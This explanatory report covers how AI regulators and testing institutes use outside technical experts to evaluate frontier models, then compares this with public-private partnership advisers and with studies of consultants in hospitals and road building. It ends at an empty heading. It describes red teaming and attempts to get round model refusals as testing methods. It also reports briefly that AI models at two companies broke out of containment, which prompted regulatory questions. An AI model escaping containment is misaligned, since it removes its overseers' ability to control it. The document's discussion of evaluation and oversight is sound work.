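# How government regulators with capable staff use outside technical experts to assess frontier AI systems

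## What does it mean for a regulator to use outside technical experts?

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act on the makers of the most capable AI models. It has its own technical staff and legal powers to demand information, inspect models and impose fines. It also pays outside organisations to build tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon.

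Regulators of nuclear plants, cars and banks employ engineers and accountants but still bring in outside specialists. So do government offices that negotiate long contracts with private builders of roads and hospitals. The practice is only a few years old in AI, and people use its terms loosely.

### Frontier AI and how people test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The EU's legal category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" covers roughly the same models.

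An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also describes more intensive kinds. In red teaming, specialists try to get a model to give harmful help. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including reporting, and several weeks for full red teaming or an uplift study.

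An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. It may include evaluations, but an auditor may also read the company's emergency plans or check who can access the files that hold its models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits into those of governance, of security and of the model itself. Auditors have few standards for checking the models themselves, and the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

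A test score depends on the tester as well as the model. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. Testers rewrite their instructions, let the model search the web or run programs, train it on similar tasks, and look for ways round its refusals. A poor result can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will get a result that is too high, so careful testers use one set of tasks for tuning and another for scoring.

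What testers can examine depends on how much access the company gives them. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access falls between the two. Testers might get a version of the model without safeguards, for instance, but not the weights. The AI Office has recently taken an interest in "embedded evaluation", which involves much more access than most outsiders have had. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes it as employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

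### Regulators, testing institutes and the experts they hire

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from companies, order changes or impose penalties. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may demand access to source code, model weights and everything the company's employees can reach. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

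A government testing institute evaluates AI models but cannot give developers orders or punish them. Britain's AI Security Institute is one example. Its American counterpart, housed in the federal standards agency NIST, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Many people still know CAISSI by its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST's website uses both names.

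The two kinds of body are less distinct in the United States than the definitions imply. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company that believes it cannot safely launch without the government's approval will treat a voluntary test much like a compulsory one. A bill introduced in November would make reviews mandatory, but it is still in committee.

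A regulator's findings may lead to a fine, so the company can contest them, whereas a testing institute's findings inform ministers, the public and the company. Tests by a regulator's outside experts therefore have to withstand scrutiny from the company's experts. Under the European Commission's rules, the company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and technical experts it has engaged can inspect documents in the Commission's file under confidentiality terms.

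Outside experts come to assess a model in two ways. A government-hired expert is an outside person or organisation that a public body selects, pays and directs. A company-hired evaluator assesses an AI company's models or practices by agreement with that company, whether or not it is paid. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists ways other than payment for a company to keep control: it can choose the questions and methods, grant or refuse access, and decide who hears the results. An unpaid university team that needs the company's permission to publish therefore counts as company-hired.

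Governments rely on company-hired evaluators too. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Act provides for external evaluators in companies' assessments of their own models, and the AI Office is developing a system to score the evaluators' qualifications and independence. In Washington, several companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 committing them to third-party auditors. A committee of each company's own board will review the auditors' reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

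### Five ways to bring an expert in

A public body that wants its own expert can choose from several arrangements. The table shows the usual pattern, but individual agreements vary, most of all on who owns the result.

| Arrangement | Who selects the expert | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for a defined task | The public body, usually after competing bids | The public body, at an agreed price | The contractor, within a written specification | Usually the public body, if the contract says so |
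| Standing pool | The public body, which vets experts in advance and picks from the list | The public body, for each assignment | The public body sets each assignment | Usually the public body |
| Advisory panel | The public body or a minister appoints individuals | The public body, through fees or expenses | Members form their own opinions on an agenda that the public body largely sets | The panel owns its opinion; the public body may follow it or not |
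| Secondment (a loan of an employee) | The public body and the home employer agree on a person | The home employer, the public body or both | The public body's managers | The public body |
| Help from another public laboratory | The laboratory assigns its own scientists | Public funds, from either budget | The two bodies jointly, under an agreement | Whatever the agreement provides; secrecy rules may limit sharing |

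Ownership of an AI test matters because a company that obtains the questions can train its model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the call for bids behind the AI Office's contracts, requires the winners to develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes one such contract, which covers three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The same call for bids includes red teaming and uplift studies on demand, so a contract for a defined task can become more like a standing pool of experts.

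A regulator keeps a pool of experts mainly to save time. The European Commission may draw up a list of independent experts after an open call and then appoint from it without a further selection procedure. This helps when a model is weeks from release, because an ordinary tender would take months. The Commission may also appoint members of its scientific panel, independent experts who advise on enforcement, to carry out an evaluation directly. The same person can therefore advise on the panel and later run a test, with different duties in each role.

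An expert on secondment works inside the regulator alongside its permanent staff, sees the same information and usually returns to their old employer afterwards. This can create a conflict of interest if that employer does business with the companies under review.

A regulator can also get outside help from another public body instead of a firm. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The American centre develops and runs evaluations with the Departments of Defense and Energy, among others. Sometimes there is no private alternative. Anderljung and colleagues note that the only people who know how to counter biological weapons may be a few in government.

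### The steps of an assessment

Stein and colleagues propose dividing an assessment into three steps, regardless of who carries them out: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. To illustrate these steps, suppose a company called Northgate is about to release a model called N5. A regulator wants to know whether N5 could give someone with basic laboratory training the kind of practical help a virologist would. The testers can't let anyone attempt to make a weapon, so they need a harmless substitute task.

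To develop the method, virologists and software engineers write 100 questions, each with a marking guide, about problems in routine work with harmless viruses. For example, a culture has died or a reading makes no sense, and the model must say what to do next. They also give the questions to practising specialists, who typically score 60, and the regulator decides in advance to look more closely at any model that reaches that score. Much of the difficulty is in showing that a model's skill with harmless viruses is evidence of its skill with dangerous ones.

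To collect the evidence, the testers first try the public version of N5, which refuses 35 of the questions and scores 38. The regulator then obtains a version without safeguards. The engineers add a tool that searches scientific papers, improve their prompts on a separate set of practice questions, and run the test again. A second AI model marks the answers using the guides, and N5 now scores 68.

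Judging starts with interpreting N5's score of 68 out of 100. Two virologists reread the answers and reject 12 that the automatic marker had passed, because the advice sounds right but would fail in the lab. This lowers the score to 56. On 100 questions, a score near that level has a standard error of about five points, so N5 may be level with the specialists or somewhat behind them. The virologists must also consider whether more elicitation would have raised the score, and whether good written advice would be much use to someone with poor manual skills, which the test did not measure. They report that N5 is probably close to specialist level on written questions and recommend an uplift study.

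A regulator can use outside experts for any part of an assessment. A contractor might write the test questions for the regulator's engineers to run, or the engineers might do both and ask a public laboratory to review the answers.

The regulator still has to decide whether to make Northgate strengthen its safeguards, make it delay the release, or do nothing. That decision depends on what the law permits, how much risk the public should bear and what consequences a delay would have, all of which are outside the virologists' field. Experts can recommend a delay, but the official who signs the order makes the decision and is accountable for it. A testing institute in the same position could only report its findings to Northgate and to ministers.

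The AI Office works with its scientific panel in this way. After models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment, panel members contributed questions about the incidents, and the Office included those questions in its own requests for information to the companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Experts whom the Commission appoints may also run a whole evaluation on its behalf, but the Commission keeps the power to fine.

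Formally, then, the distinction between advising and deciding is clear. In practice, it exists only if someone at the regulator understands the advice well enough to judge it. If no official can tell whether those 12 answers deserved rejection, the virologists have in effect made the decision, regardless of who signs it.

### Capable staff

Capable staff are people who can do much of the work themselves. In the Northgate case, they could write a fair share of the questions, set up and run the model, notice that the automatic marker was scoring answers too high, and tell a sound report by a contractor from a weak one. They do not have to be able to do all of the work, or to do it all at once.

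By that measure the AI Office has at least the beginnings of a capable staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the unit's first member was a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, but, as its title indicates, the Office has since struggled to hire. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the total staff at around 125 and reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers this nowhere near enough for the risks.

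A shortage of staff explains the contracts less well in the case of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute designs and runs its own tests, and it described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, headed by leading researchers. Yet it too has paid outsiders, even for a task close to the centre of its own expertise. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice on the government's procurement website, records a contract of about £64,000 for a review of how the institute assesses risk.

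## Why do experienced public bodies still hire advisers for public-private partnerships?

Governments with decades of experience in public-private partnerships (PPPs) employ their own specialists and still hire more from outside, much as the AI Security Institute did when it paid for a review of its own methods. A PPP is a long-term contract under which a private firm finances, builds or runs a public asset or service, such as a motorway, a hospital or a water plant. Most of these contracts last between 20 and 30 years, according to the World Bank's *What is a PPP*, so a badly drafted clause can cost the public money for decades.

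The public body that signs the contract, the authority, may be a city or a hospital board that signs one only once a decade. Many governments have therefore set up a PPP unit, a specialised office that reviews or supports such contracts for other public bodies. Authorities also hire transaction advisers, outside financial, legal and technical specialists who help prepare and negotiate a contract. Even the countries with the most practice have kept hiring these advisers, although a well-staffed PPP unit reduces the need for them to some extent.

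### From feasibility study to contract

Preparation for a public-private partnership starts with a feasibility study. For a toll road, engineers sketch possible routes and estimate the cost of each, and economists forecast how many drivers would pay to use the road. Lawyers may check whether the law allows a partnership.

The authority then compares a PPP with ordinary procurement, in which it would raise the money itself and pay a builder. Private finance usually costs more than public borrowing, so a PPP has to save money elsewhere. Its supporters expect savings because one firm designs, builds and maintains the asset, and because that firm bears the cost of many delays and overruns. The result depends heavily on how much those risks are worth.

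Suppose a city wants a hospital that would cost €200 million under ordinary procurement if everything went to plan, or €220 million under a PPP, with the private firm bearing the risks. If the city's advisers expect overruns to add 15 per cent to the ordinary price, the public option comes to €230 million and the PPP looks cheaper. If they expect 8 per cent, the public option comes to €216 million and the PPP looks more expensive. The comparison therefore depends on the advisers' judgement about overruns, which few officials have seen enough hospitals built to challenge.

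*The Netherlands* (Koppenjan, Verweij and van Marrewijk, 2024), a history of Dutch PPPs in roads and waterways, describes two calculations of this sort. Dutch officials use the first to decide whether a PPP is worthwhile and the second as a reference point when they negotiate with bidders. In 2005 the government made the first calculation compulsory for infrastructure projects above €112.5 million, and later lowered the threshold to €60 million.

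If the PPP wins the comparison, the authority writes a draft contract and invites bids. For complex projects in the EU, it often uses competitive dialogue, in which it discusses possible solutions with several bidders over multiple rounds before they make final offers. It then chooses a preferred bidder and settles the remaining terms. Preparation ends at financial close, when the lenders' conditions are met and the money becomes available.

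Advisers can take part in all of these stages. The European PPP Expertise Centre's *Role and Use of Advisers in preparing and implementing PPP projects* (2014) includes an estimate of their workload on a medium-sized project, which costs €100 million to €300 million to build. The Centre is a joint initiative of the European Investment Bank, the European Commission and European governments.

| Stage | What advisers mainly do | Adviser days | Largest contribution |
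|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and defining the project | Forecast demand and costs, outline technical solutions | 165 | Technical, 150 days |
| Deciding whether to use a PPP | Build a financial model, estimate risks, compare with ordinary procurement | 180 | Financial, 85 days |
| Getting organised | Propose a timetable and a chain of decisions | 33 | Project management, 20 days |
| Preparing the tender | Carry out further studies, draft the contract and the criteria for judging bids | 165 | Technical, 62 days |
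| Bidding | Question bidders, score their offers, lead the contract negotiations | 266 | Technical, 83 days |
| Contract and financial close | Settle the final terms, review the loan agreements | 53 | Legal, 22 days |
| Managing the contract | Supervise design, monitor construction | 164 | Technical, 72 days |
| Reviewing the project afterwards | Assess how it turned out | 47 | Technical and financial, 20 days each |

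The total is 1,073 days, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. These are the Centre's estimates for a typical case, and an authority with more staff or experience can do some of the work itself.

### PPP units and experienced governments

Some PPP units mainly check projects that other public bodies prepare, while others do much of the preparation themselves. An online supplement to *The Private Scope in Public‐Private Collaborations* (Quélin and colleagues, 2019) lists units of both kinds. France's unit, set up in 2005, assessed projects before the budget ministry approved them, supplied the method for evaluating them and checked other authorities' feasibility studies. Ireland's National Development Finance Agency has the wider role of advising authorities, running procurement and managing PPP contracts.

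A unit that did all the advisers' work itself would need a large staff. Six full-time employees provide roughly 1,300 days of work a year, not much more than the European PPP Expertise Centre estimates advisers provide on one medium-sized project. The six would also have to cover engineering, finance and law between them.

An authority may want outside advisers even in a country with a very good PPP unit, because the adviser often serves the authority buying the hospital or road, not the unit. For example, an expert unit may sensibly tell an inexperienced hospital board to hire a good lawyer. The board's decision to hire one doesn't show whether the unit's own experts needed help. Some units can give the advice themselves, and the Centre counts them among the advisers an authority can use, alongside law firms and financial and technical companies.

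The PPP Certification Guide, a textbook for a professional qualification in public-private partnerships (PPPs), says that even governments with long PPP experience lack some of the skills they need. It says all of these governments hire outside specialists for detailed technical tasks such as feasibility studies and contract drafting. The guide gives examples, but no survey to show that all of them do this.

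Australian state governments tend to hire leading private law firms for PPPs, even though they already employ lawyers in their attorney-general's departments. The government lawyers know administrative law well, but the private firms know more about construction and project finance, the type of lending used for PPPs, in which the loan is repaid from the project's own income.

### The Dutch example

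The guide's other example is the Netherlands, where outside advisers at first made up about 75 per cent of the people working on any given PPP. The share of officials slowly grew as they became more familiar with the work and better qualified to do it. The Dutch government initially hired British firms, which had more experience of PPPs, and over time replaced them with Dutch firms that had proved their skill.

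The 75 per cent figure comes from *Benchmarking Indonesia's PPP Program*, a 2009 report by the consulting firm Castalia for the World Bank. The guide cites page 21 of that report but does not give dates for the Dutch figure, the number of projects or how far the share eventually fell. *Unlocking the Public-Private Partnerships Deadlock in Indonesia* (Wibisono, Delmon and Hahm, 2011), a World Bank paper to which Castalia and other consultancies contributed, uses the Netherlands as a benchmark for Indonesia but does not repeat the figure. The 75 per cent figure is best treated as one consultancy's rough description of the early years.

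The direction of the change is easier to believe, because the Dutch government was building up its own staff in the same period. Koppenjan and colleagues trace this to 1998, when a knowledge centre associated with the finance ministry began to promote PPPs and advise on individual projects. The government closed the centre in 2006 and expected other ministries to develop their own expertise. By then Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that builds and maintains national roads and waterways, had been ordered to carry out 12 projects as PPPs. It set up an expertise centre and recruited people with new skills. Officials also used a standard contract, which they updated several times, so they didn't have to start afresh on each deal. By the end of 2012 the government was carrying out 13 PPPs worth €6 billion.

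However, experience in negotiating PPPs did not prepare officials to manage them. When the first Dutch projects moved from construction into operation and maintenance, nobody had managed those phases before, and misunderstandings, disagreements and delays followed. The national audit office reported in 2013 that the government had often failed to penalise contractors for poor performance because it wanted to keep good relations with them. It also found that frequent contract changes were adding to costs.

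Rijkswaterstaat also lost its own design expertise in these years, according to a 2019 report that the Dutch government commissioned from McKinsey, another consultancy. The report attributes the loss to a policy with the motto "the Market, Unless", under which Rijkswaterstaat left much of its work to private firms. Those firms were contractors, not advisers, so the loss is weak evidence about transaction advice, but it is relevant to whether outside help replaces staff.

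### Why authorities hire advisers

The first reason the European PPP Expertise Centre gives for hiring advisers is the breadth of skills that a PPP requires. An authority needs people who understand engineering, demand forecasts, finance, tax, accounting, insurance and several branches of law, and who have practice in making deals. An authority that rarely signs PPPs is unlikely to have all these people, or to keep them if it does.

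Officials' knowledge also goes out of date. Lenders change their terms, new clauses become standard in contracts, and builders lose interest in some types of project. An adviser who worked on four deals last year has seen what bidders currently accept, while an official whose last deal closed six years ago may remember the principles but still ask for a guarantee that no bank will now give. This applies equally to capable and weak staff, as long as they see fewer deals than the adviser does.

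Another reason is the workload, which the Centre calls "unusual, intensive and non-recurrent". It estimates that a medium-sized project needs 214 days of legal advice, including 73 for the bidding stage and only four for getting organised. An authority that employed a PPP lawyer for ten years and signed one such contract in that time would pay ten years' salary for about one year's work.

By the same arithmetic, permanent staff make more sense where projects are frequent. Each medium-sized project needs 281 days of financial advice, so a PPP unit that supported eight a year could keep about ten financial specialists busy. It might still need extra people when three tenders coincided, but it would have no good reason to buy nearly all of its financial advice outside. The Dutch share of advisers fell as the number of projects grew, which is what one would expect.

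The Centre adds that well-known advisers reassure potential bidders. Preparing a bid is expensive, and firms are more willing to spend the money if they believe the authority knows what it is doing. This may be a real advantage, but well-known advisers also benefit when authorities believe it.

Wibisono and colleagues observe that PPP experts are also difficult to hire at government salaries. They recommended that Indonesia create a team of mostly investment bankers and lawyers and employ it through a state-owned company, which could pay market rates and buy services faster than a ministry. Britain instead borrowed project finance experts from commercial banks and law firms, while South Africa and Egypt at first placed long-term consultants inside their PPP units. The planning agencies in Colombia and the Philippines employed economists and finance graduates and added outside advisers who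 had worked on transactions.

Some of these reasons should matter less as a government gains experience with PPPs. The Centre wrote its guidance especially for authorities with little experience of PPPs, and much of its case for hiring advisers rests on the fact that they seldom sign one. Wibisono and colleagues likewise write that officials "initially" lack the specialised skills they need. But a government that has signed many contracts still has to deal with sudden peaks in work and low public salaries, and it still needs current market knowledge and narrow specialisms such as the one the Australian states buy from law firms.

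These reasons also have less independent support than the number of documents implies. The PPP Certification Guide repeats the argument about rare and outdated skills in a separate chapter, but takes it from the Centre, so the two amount to one source. It also quotes Jagun and Marques de Sa, who wrote in 2006 that independent advice is "essential" to successful partnerships, in a series from IP3, a firm that trained and advised governments on PPPs. Castalia, the source of the Dutch figure, sells advice too. People who sell advice are well placed to know what advisers do, but they also have an interest in describing the work as indispensable. None of these sources compares similar projects with and without advisers, which would be the obvious way to find out how much the advice helped.

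The guide notes that officials can also learn from the specialists they hire, and this could eventually reduce the need for advisers. The Centre recommends making this a condition of the appointment, for instance by requiring advisers to write guidance notes or give training when the job ends. An adviser who does this well leaves less work for the next contract, so an authority has good reason to write the duty into the current one and check that it is done.

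### Capable governments and their private partners

Quélin and colleagues studied a related question, how much of each PPP project the private partner took on, using statistical evidence from two decades of agreements worldwide. They did not study the hiring of advisers, who are supposed to help the government negotiate against the private partner that builds or runs the asset.

They scored each contract from 0 to 3. A contract scored 0 if a private firm built a facility, transferred ownership to the government and leased it back. It scored 3 if one private partner designed, built, financed and operated the project. To measure the government's capability, they counted the country's earlier PPPs in the same sector and the years since it had set up a PPP unit. They also divided countries into those with stronger and those with weaker institutions, based on the quality of the bureaucracy, transparency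 and the absence of corruption.

Governments that had signed more PPPs gave their private partners a larger share of the work in countries with strong institutions, but a smaller share in countries with weak ones. PPP units seemed to partly make up for weak institutions, since private partners could have a wide role in countries with such units even where the rest of the state functioned poorly.

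One plausible explanation is that officials who know how to write and supervise a contract are more comfortable handing over a larger one. If so, private involvement would grow with public skill, at least in well-governed countries. That fits with how experienced governments tend to buy outside help, but it is only an analogy.

The measures are also fairly crude. About 70 per cent of the contracts received the same score, 2, so the results depend a good deal on the other 30 per cent. A tiny unit counts the same as a large one if both opened in the same year. A larger private role also does not mean a better project, because a weak government might negotiate badly and hand over too much.

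### When the adviser has a stake

The most serious objection to using advisers this way is that they may shape decisions from which they profit. *Partnerships and the role of financial advisors*, a 2007 article in *Policy & Politics*, makes this case about the British government's policy on public-private partnerships. Private advisers, mostly from the Big Four accounting firms, developed the policy and the procedures for appraising projects. They then appraised individual projects and advised both public and private clients. Some of the firms also owned shares in projects or were important subcontractors on them. They later wrote evaluations of the same policy. The article concludes that private firms had in effect taken over making and carrying out public policy.

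In the hospital example, an accounting firm might help the finance ministry write the rules for estimating overruns, then apply them to the city's hospital and estimate an overrun of 15 per cent instead of 8, which would make the PPP look like good value. The same firm might be advising a bidder on another hospital at the time, and the ministry might later ask it whether the whole programme had saved money. The higher estimate wouldn't require anyone to cheat. A firm that earns its living from PPPs may sincerely believe that public projects overrun by 15 per cent, and it would have little reason to look for evidence that they don't.

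How an authority pays its advisers can create a similar bias within a single project. Financial and legal advisers sometimes receive part of their pay as a success fee at financial close. If the study concludes that the city should build the hospital itself, they don't receive that fee because there is no financial close. Long contracts have the same weakness, because an adviser would lose years of expected work on a PPP if the authority chose ordinary procurement.

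The literature on PPPs contains no full reply to the 2007 article, but the European PPP Expertise Centre offers a partial one. It accepts that conflicts of interest are a real danger. Most firms that advise governments on PPPs also advise private clients, and some work closely with companies that may bid. The Centre says advisers may propose and recommend, but the authority must make the final decision and remain able to make it.

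It also advises authorities to examine each adviser's ties before appointing it and to be careful with success fees, especially while they are still deciding whether to use a PPP. They can pay for defined pieces of work instead. The Centre often favours a short contract for the initial assessment and a separate, longer one for the tender and what follows. If the authority also bars the first adviser from bidding for the longer contract, that adviser gains nothing from recommending a PPP. The Centre does not recommend this restriction, and it points out that an adviser who has known a project from the start gives better service.

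These measures deal reasonably well with a biased adviser on a single hospital project. They are less convincing as an answer to the broader charge in the 2007 article, because an authority can make the final decision itself and still follow rules that the advisers' own firms wrote. The Centre concedes that an adviser is, to some extent, the only one who can judge its own performance, because the authority is buying expertise it lacks. Such an authority can formally reject a recommendation but has little basis for doing so.

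Some governments also have people outside the project review it. In the Australian state of Victoria, a panel of experts with no direct part in the project reviews it at five points, from the first strategic assessment to an evaluation of the benefits, according to the PPP Certification Guide. In Portugal, the finance ministry checks PPPs at several stages and can stop one that is unaffordable or poor value. Either check could catch an inflated estimate for the hospital if the reviewers test the 15 per cent against the record of past projects and don't only confirm that the advisers followed the official method.

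A government that wants a fresh opinion on the method itself has fewer people to ask. A few advisory firms work only for public bodies, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, and a government could hire them to write or review its rules. It would then have fewer firms to choose from, and their advisers might know less about what private bidders are thinking.

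## Do outside experts replace in-house staff or depend on them?

The Dutch government relied less on outside advisers for public-private partnerships as its own officials became more skilled, while Australian states employ many lawyers and still buy legal advice. Both patterns make sense, because outside experts may do work that staff would otherwise do, or may supply knowledge that is only useful if staff understand it. A government deciding how many specialists to employ needs to know which of these it is paying for.

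### Substitutes and complements

In-house staff and outside experts are substitutes if a public body with more staff gains less from each extra day of advice, in which case it should buy less of it. They are complements if staff make the advice more useful by asking better questions and spotting mistakes, and a body with more staff may then buy more.

Let V(S, E) be the value of the work that S employees and E days of outside advice produce together. The cross-derivative ∂²V/∂S∂E measures how much an extra employee changes the value of an extra day of advice. It is negative if employees and outside advice are substitutes and positive if they are complements.

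The same employee can replace one outside expert and make others more valuable. Suppose the regulator in the Northgate example recruits an engineer who can run tests on AI models, so it no longer needs a contractor to run them. The engineer is also good at elicitation, so the questions that outside virologists write now produce a score that reflects what the model can really do.

Researchers can seldom observe the value of advice, so they usually look at how much of it organisations buy. This is a weaker test of whether staff make advice more useful, because an organisation with more staff may buy more advice for other reasons. It may have more projects or more money, or its managers may like to have a well-known firm behind their decisions.

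### Managers and consultants in English hospitals

*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) tested the two hypotheses on hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). It used 641 annual records, covering about 125 trusts a year from 2008/09 to 2013/14. It compared each trust's spending on management consultants with the share of its employees who were managers (2.2 per cent on average). It also looked at the share of those managers (about 16 per cent) who did "internal consulting", such as planning and redesigning other people's work.

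The average trust spent £1.5 million a year on consultants, and trusts with more managers spent more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that trusts with a 10 per cent higher share of managers, or about nine more people in an average trust, spent 3.4 per cent more, roughly £51,600. But their published coefficient implies an increase of 7 to 8 per cent, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the amount.

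Trusts whose managers did more internal consulting spent less. The estimated fall is 4.3 per cent, or about £65,300, which matches the coefficient for a one-percentage-point rise in internal consultants' share of all managers. That rise is roughly one person in an average trust, which has about 90 managers.

Both results can be true because the two groups do different jobs. A manager who runs outpatient clinics has problems to solve and some influence over the budget, but may have little experience of redesigning a service, and so hires a consultant. A trust with its own redesign team can give the job to that team, whose members may also see consultants as rivals or know enough about the work to recognise a poor-value proposal.

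The first result looks like evidence that managers and consultants are complements, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe it that way, but their explanation is largely political. Hospital managers have less status than doctors and may use consultants' reputations to strengthen their own position. If so, trusts with more managers would buy more advice even if they benefited from it no more than other trusts. The second result is a clearer case of substitution, with employees replacing consultants who have the same skills.

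The conclusions are also stronger than the statistics justify. In the main analysis, the link between more managers and more spending is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it is much stronger in a second analysis. To test whether having more managers causes more spending, the researchers used instrumental variables, which should affect consultancy spending only through the number of managers. One of these was the trust's consultancy spending in the previous year, which probably affects this year's spending directly, as the same research group had found in an earlier study.

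### Are hospitals that use consultants less efficient?

The earlier study, *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022), analysed 495 annual records from NHS trusts between 2009/10 and 2012/13. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, the researchers found that each extra £100 a trust spent on consultants in one year was associated with £52 to £59 of extra spending on them the next year. They conclude that using consultants inflates later demand for them. But a trust with a three-year building project might need advice in all three years, even if nobody persuaded it to buy more.

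Sturdy and colleagues also found that trusts that spent more on consultants had higher costs relative to their workload and size. In an earlier paper covering the same four years, *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues estimated that every £100,000 spent on consultancy raised a trust's score by 0.1 points on a cost index, where 100 is the national average, and added about £880 to its total costs. A trust with average consultancy spending of £1.2 million would therefore lose about £10,600 a year on top of the fees. The consulting industry's trade body, by contrast, claims that clients gain £6 for every £1 they spend.

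The two estimates of lost efficiency are hard to reconcile. A rise of 0.1 points means treatment costs 0.1 per cent more. The average trust in the sample spent about £325 million a year, so the loss could be as much as £325,000, far more than the other estimate of £880. A university press release, *Research finds NHS use of management consultants is a harmful habit* (2021), gives a third figure, a loss of 3.5 to 8 per cent, without specifying how large an increase in consultancy would cause it. The research is better evidence that consultancy and inefficiency are associated than of how large the effect is.

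Even that link may run the other way, because a trust that is losing money may hire consultants because it is inefficient. The researchers checked for this reverse causation. Spending on consultants in one year predicted inefficiency in the next, but inefficiency in one year did not significantly predict spending in the next. They also adjusted for each trust's efficiency the year before.

These checks make simple reverse causation less likely, but a third factor could still explain the pattern. Suppose a trust decides to replace its patient records system. It hires consultants to plan the change in the first year, and its costs rise in the second because staff are learning the new system while the old one is still running. Replacing the system caused both the hiring of consultants and the later inefficiency.

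It is also unclear how far the result applies to technical experts, because the spending studied was on advice about strategy, management and operations. The accounts record only total spending on this advice, so the researchers couldn't separate good projects from bad ones. A later policy summary of the group's work, the University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector*, says that bringing work in-house mostly makes sense but that public bodies will always need some outside expertise.

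### Staff, consultants and the price of a road

Road repairs are easier to compare than hospitals, since resurfacing a mile of road is a fairly similar job everywhere. In American states, state engineers or outside consultants draw up the plans, private builders bid for the work, and the state usually hires the lowest bidder.

For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed 123 state officials and 211 builders and collected the costs of 250 road resurfacing projects, five from each state. They asked how the use of consultants affected costs. In states where respondents rated that effect one standard deviation worse, resurfacing cost 19 per cent more, or about $70,000 per lane-mile (a mile of a single lane). The difference excludes consultants' fees because the researchers counted only what states paid the builders.

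The most likely explanation is poor planning. If a consultant who doesn't know the road leaves details out of the plan, builders raise their bids to cover the risk. If the winning builder then finds extra work to do, the state has to negotiate a contract change with no other bidder to keep the price down. One builder complained that outside inspectors asked for the builder's measurements so they could match them. Builders have their own reasons to dislike inspectors, but if this happens, the state is paying for inspections that don't independently check the builder's work.

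The survey can't show that consultants caused the higher costs. Only 13.5 per cent of the officials and 3 per cent of the builders contacted replied. The researchers also asked whether consultants raise costs rather than how much a state uses them, and people in expensive states may be quicker to blame consultants.

Newer evidence from California is stronger, although it concerns the state's own engineers. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, studied what happened when engineers retired from the state's 12 highway districts. When the share of engineers retiring in a year rose by one percentage point, average project costs rose by 4.3 per cent and projects took nearly 12 days longer. Pension rules largely determine when engineers retire, so rising costs are less likely to have driven them out. The researchers estimate that losing 1 per cent of the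 state's engineers, about 60 people, would save $14.4 million in pay and benefits but add $80.2 million to the cost of roads.

Costs also depended on which engineers were good at their jobs. The researchers judged quality by how much engineers earned compared with others in the same job. Projects cost 11 per cent less per mile when the project head, who oversees the project from planning to completion, was one standard deviation better. Having only a better construction head, who manages the builder on site, made no clear difference to total cost, probably because the plan and the contract had already settled most of it. This suggests that a public body needs its own expertise most before it signs a contract.

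Liscow and colleagues also report that 88 per cent of officials were concerned about understaffing. Many states no longer have enough engineers, so they hire consultants to do the work instead. The higher costs suggest that consultants are a poor substitute when few engineers are left to direct and check them.

### Absorptive capacity and hollowing out

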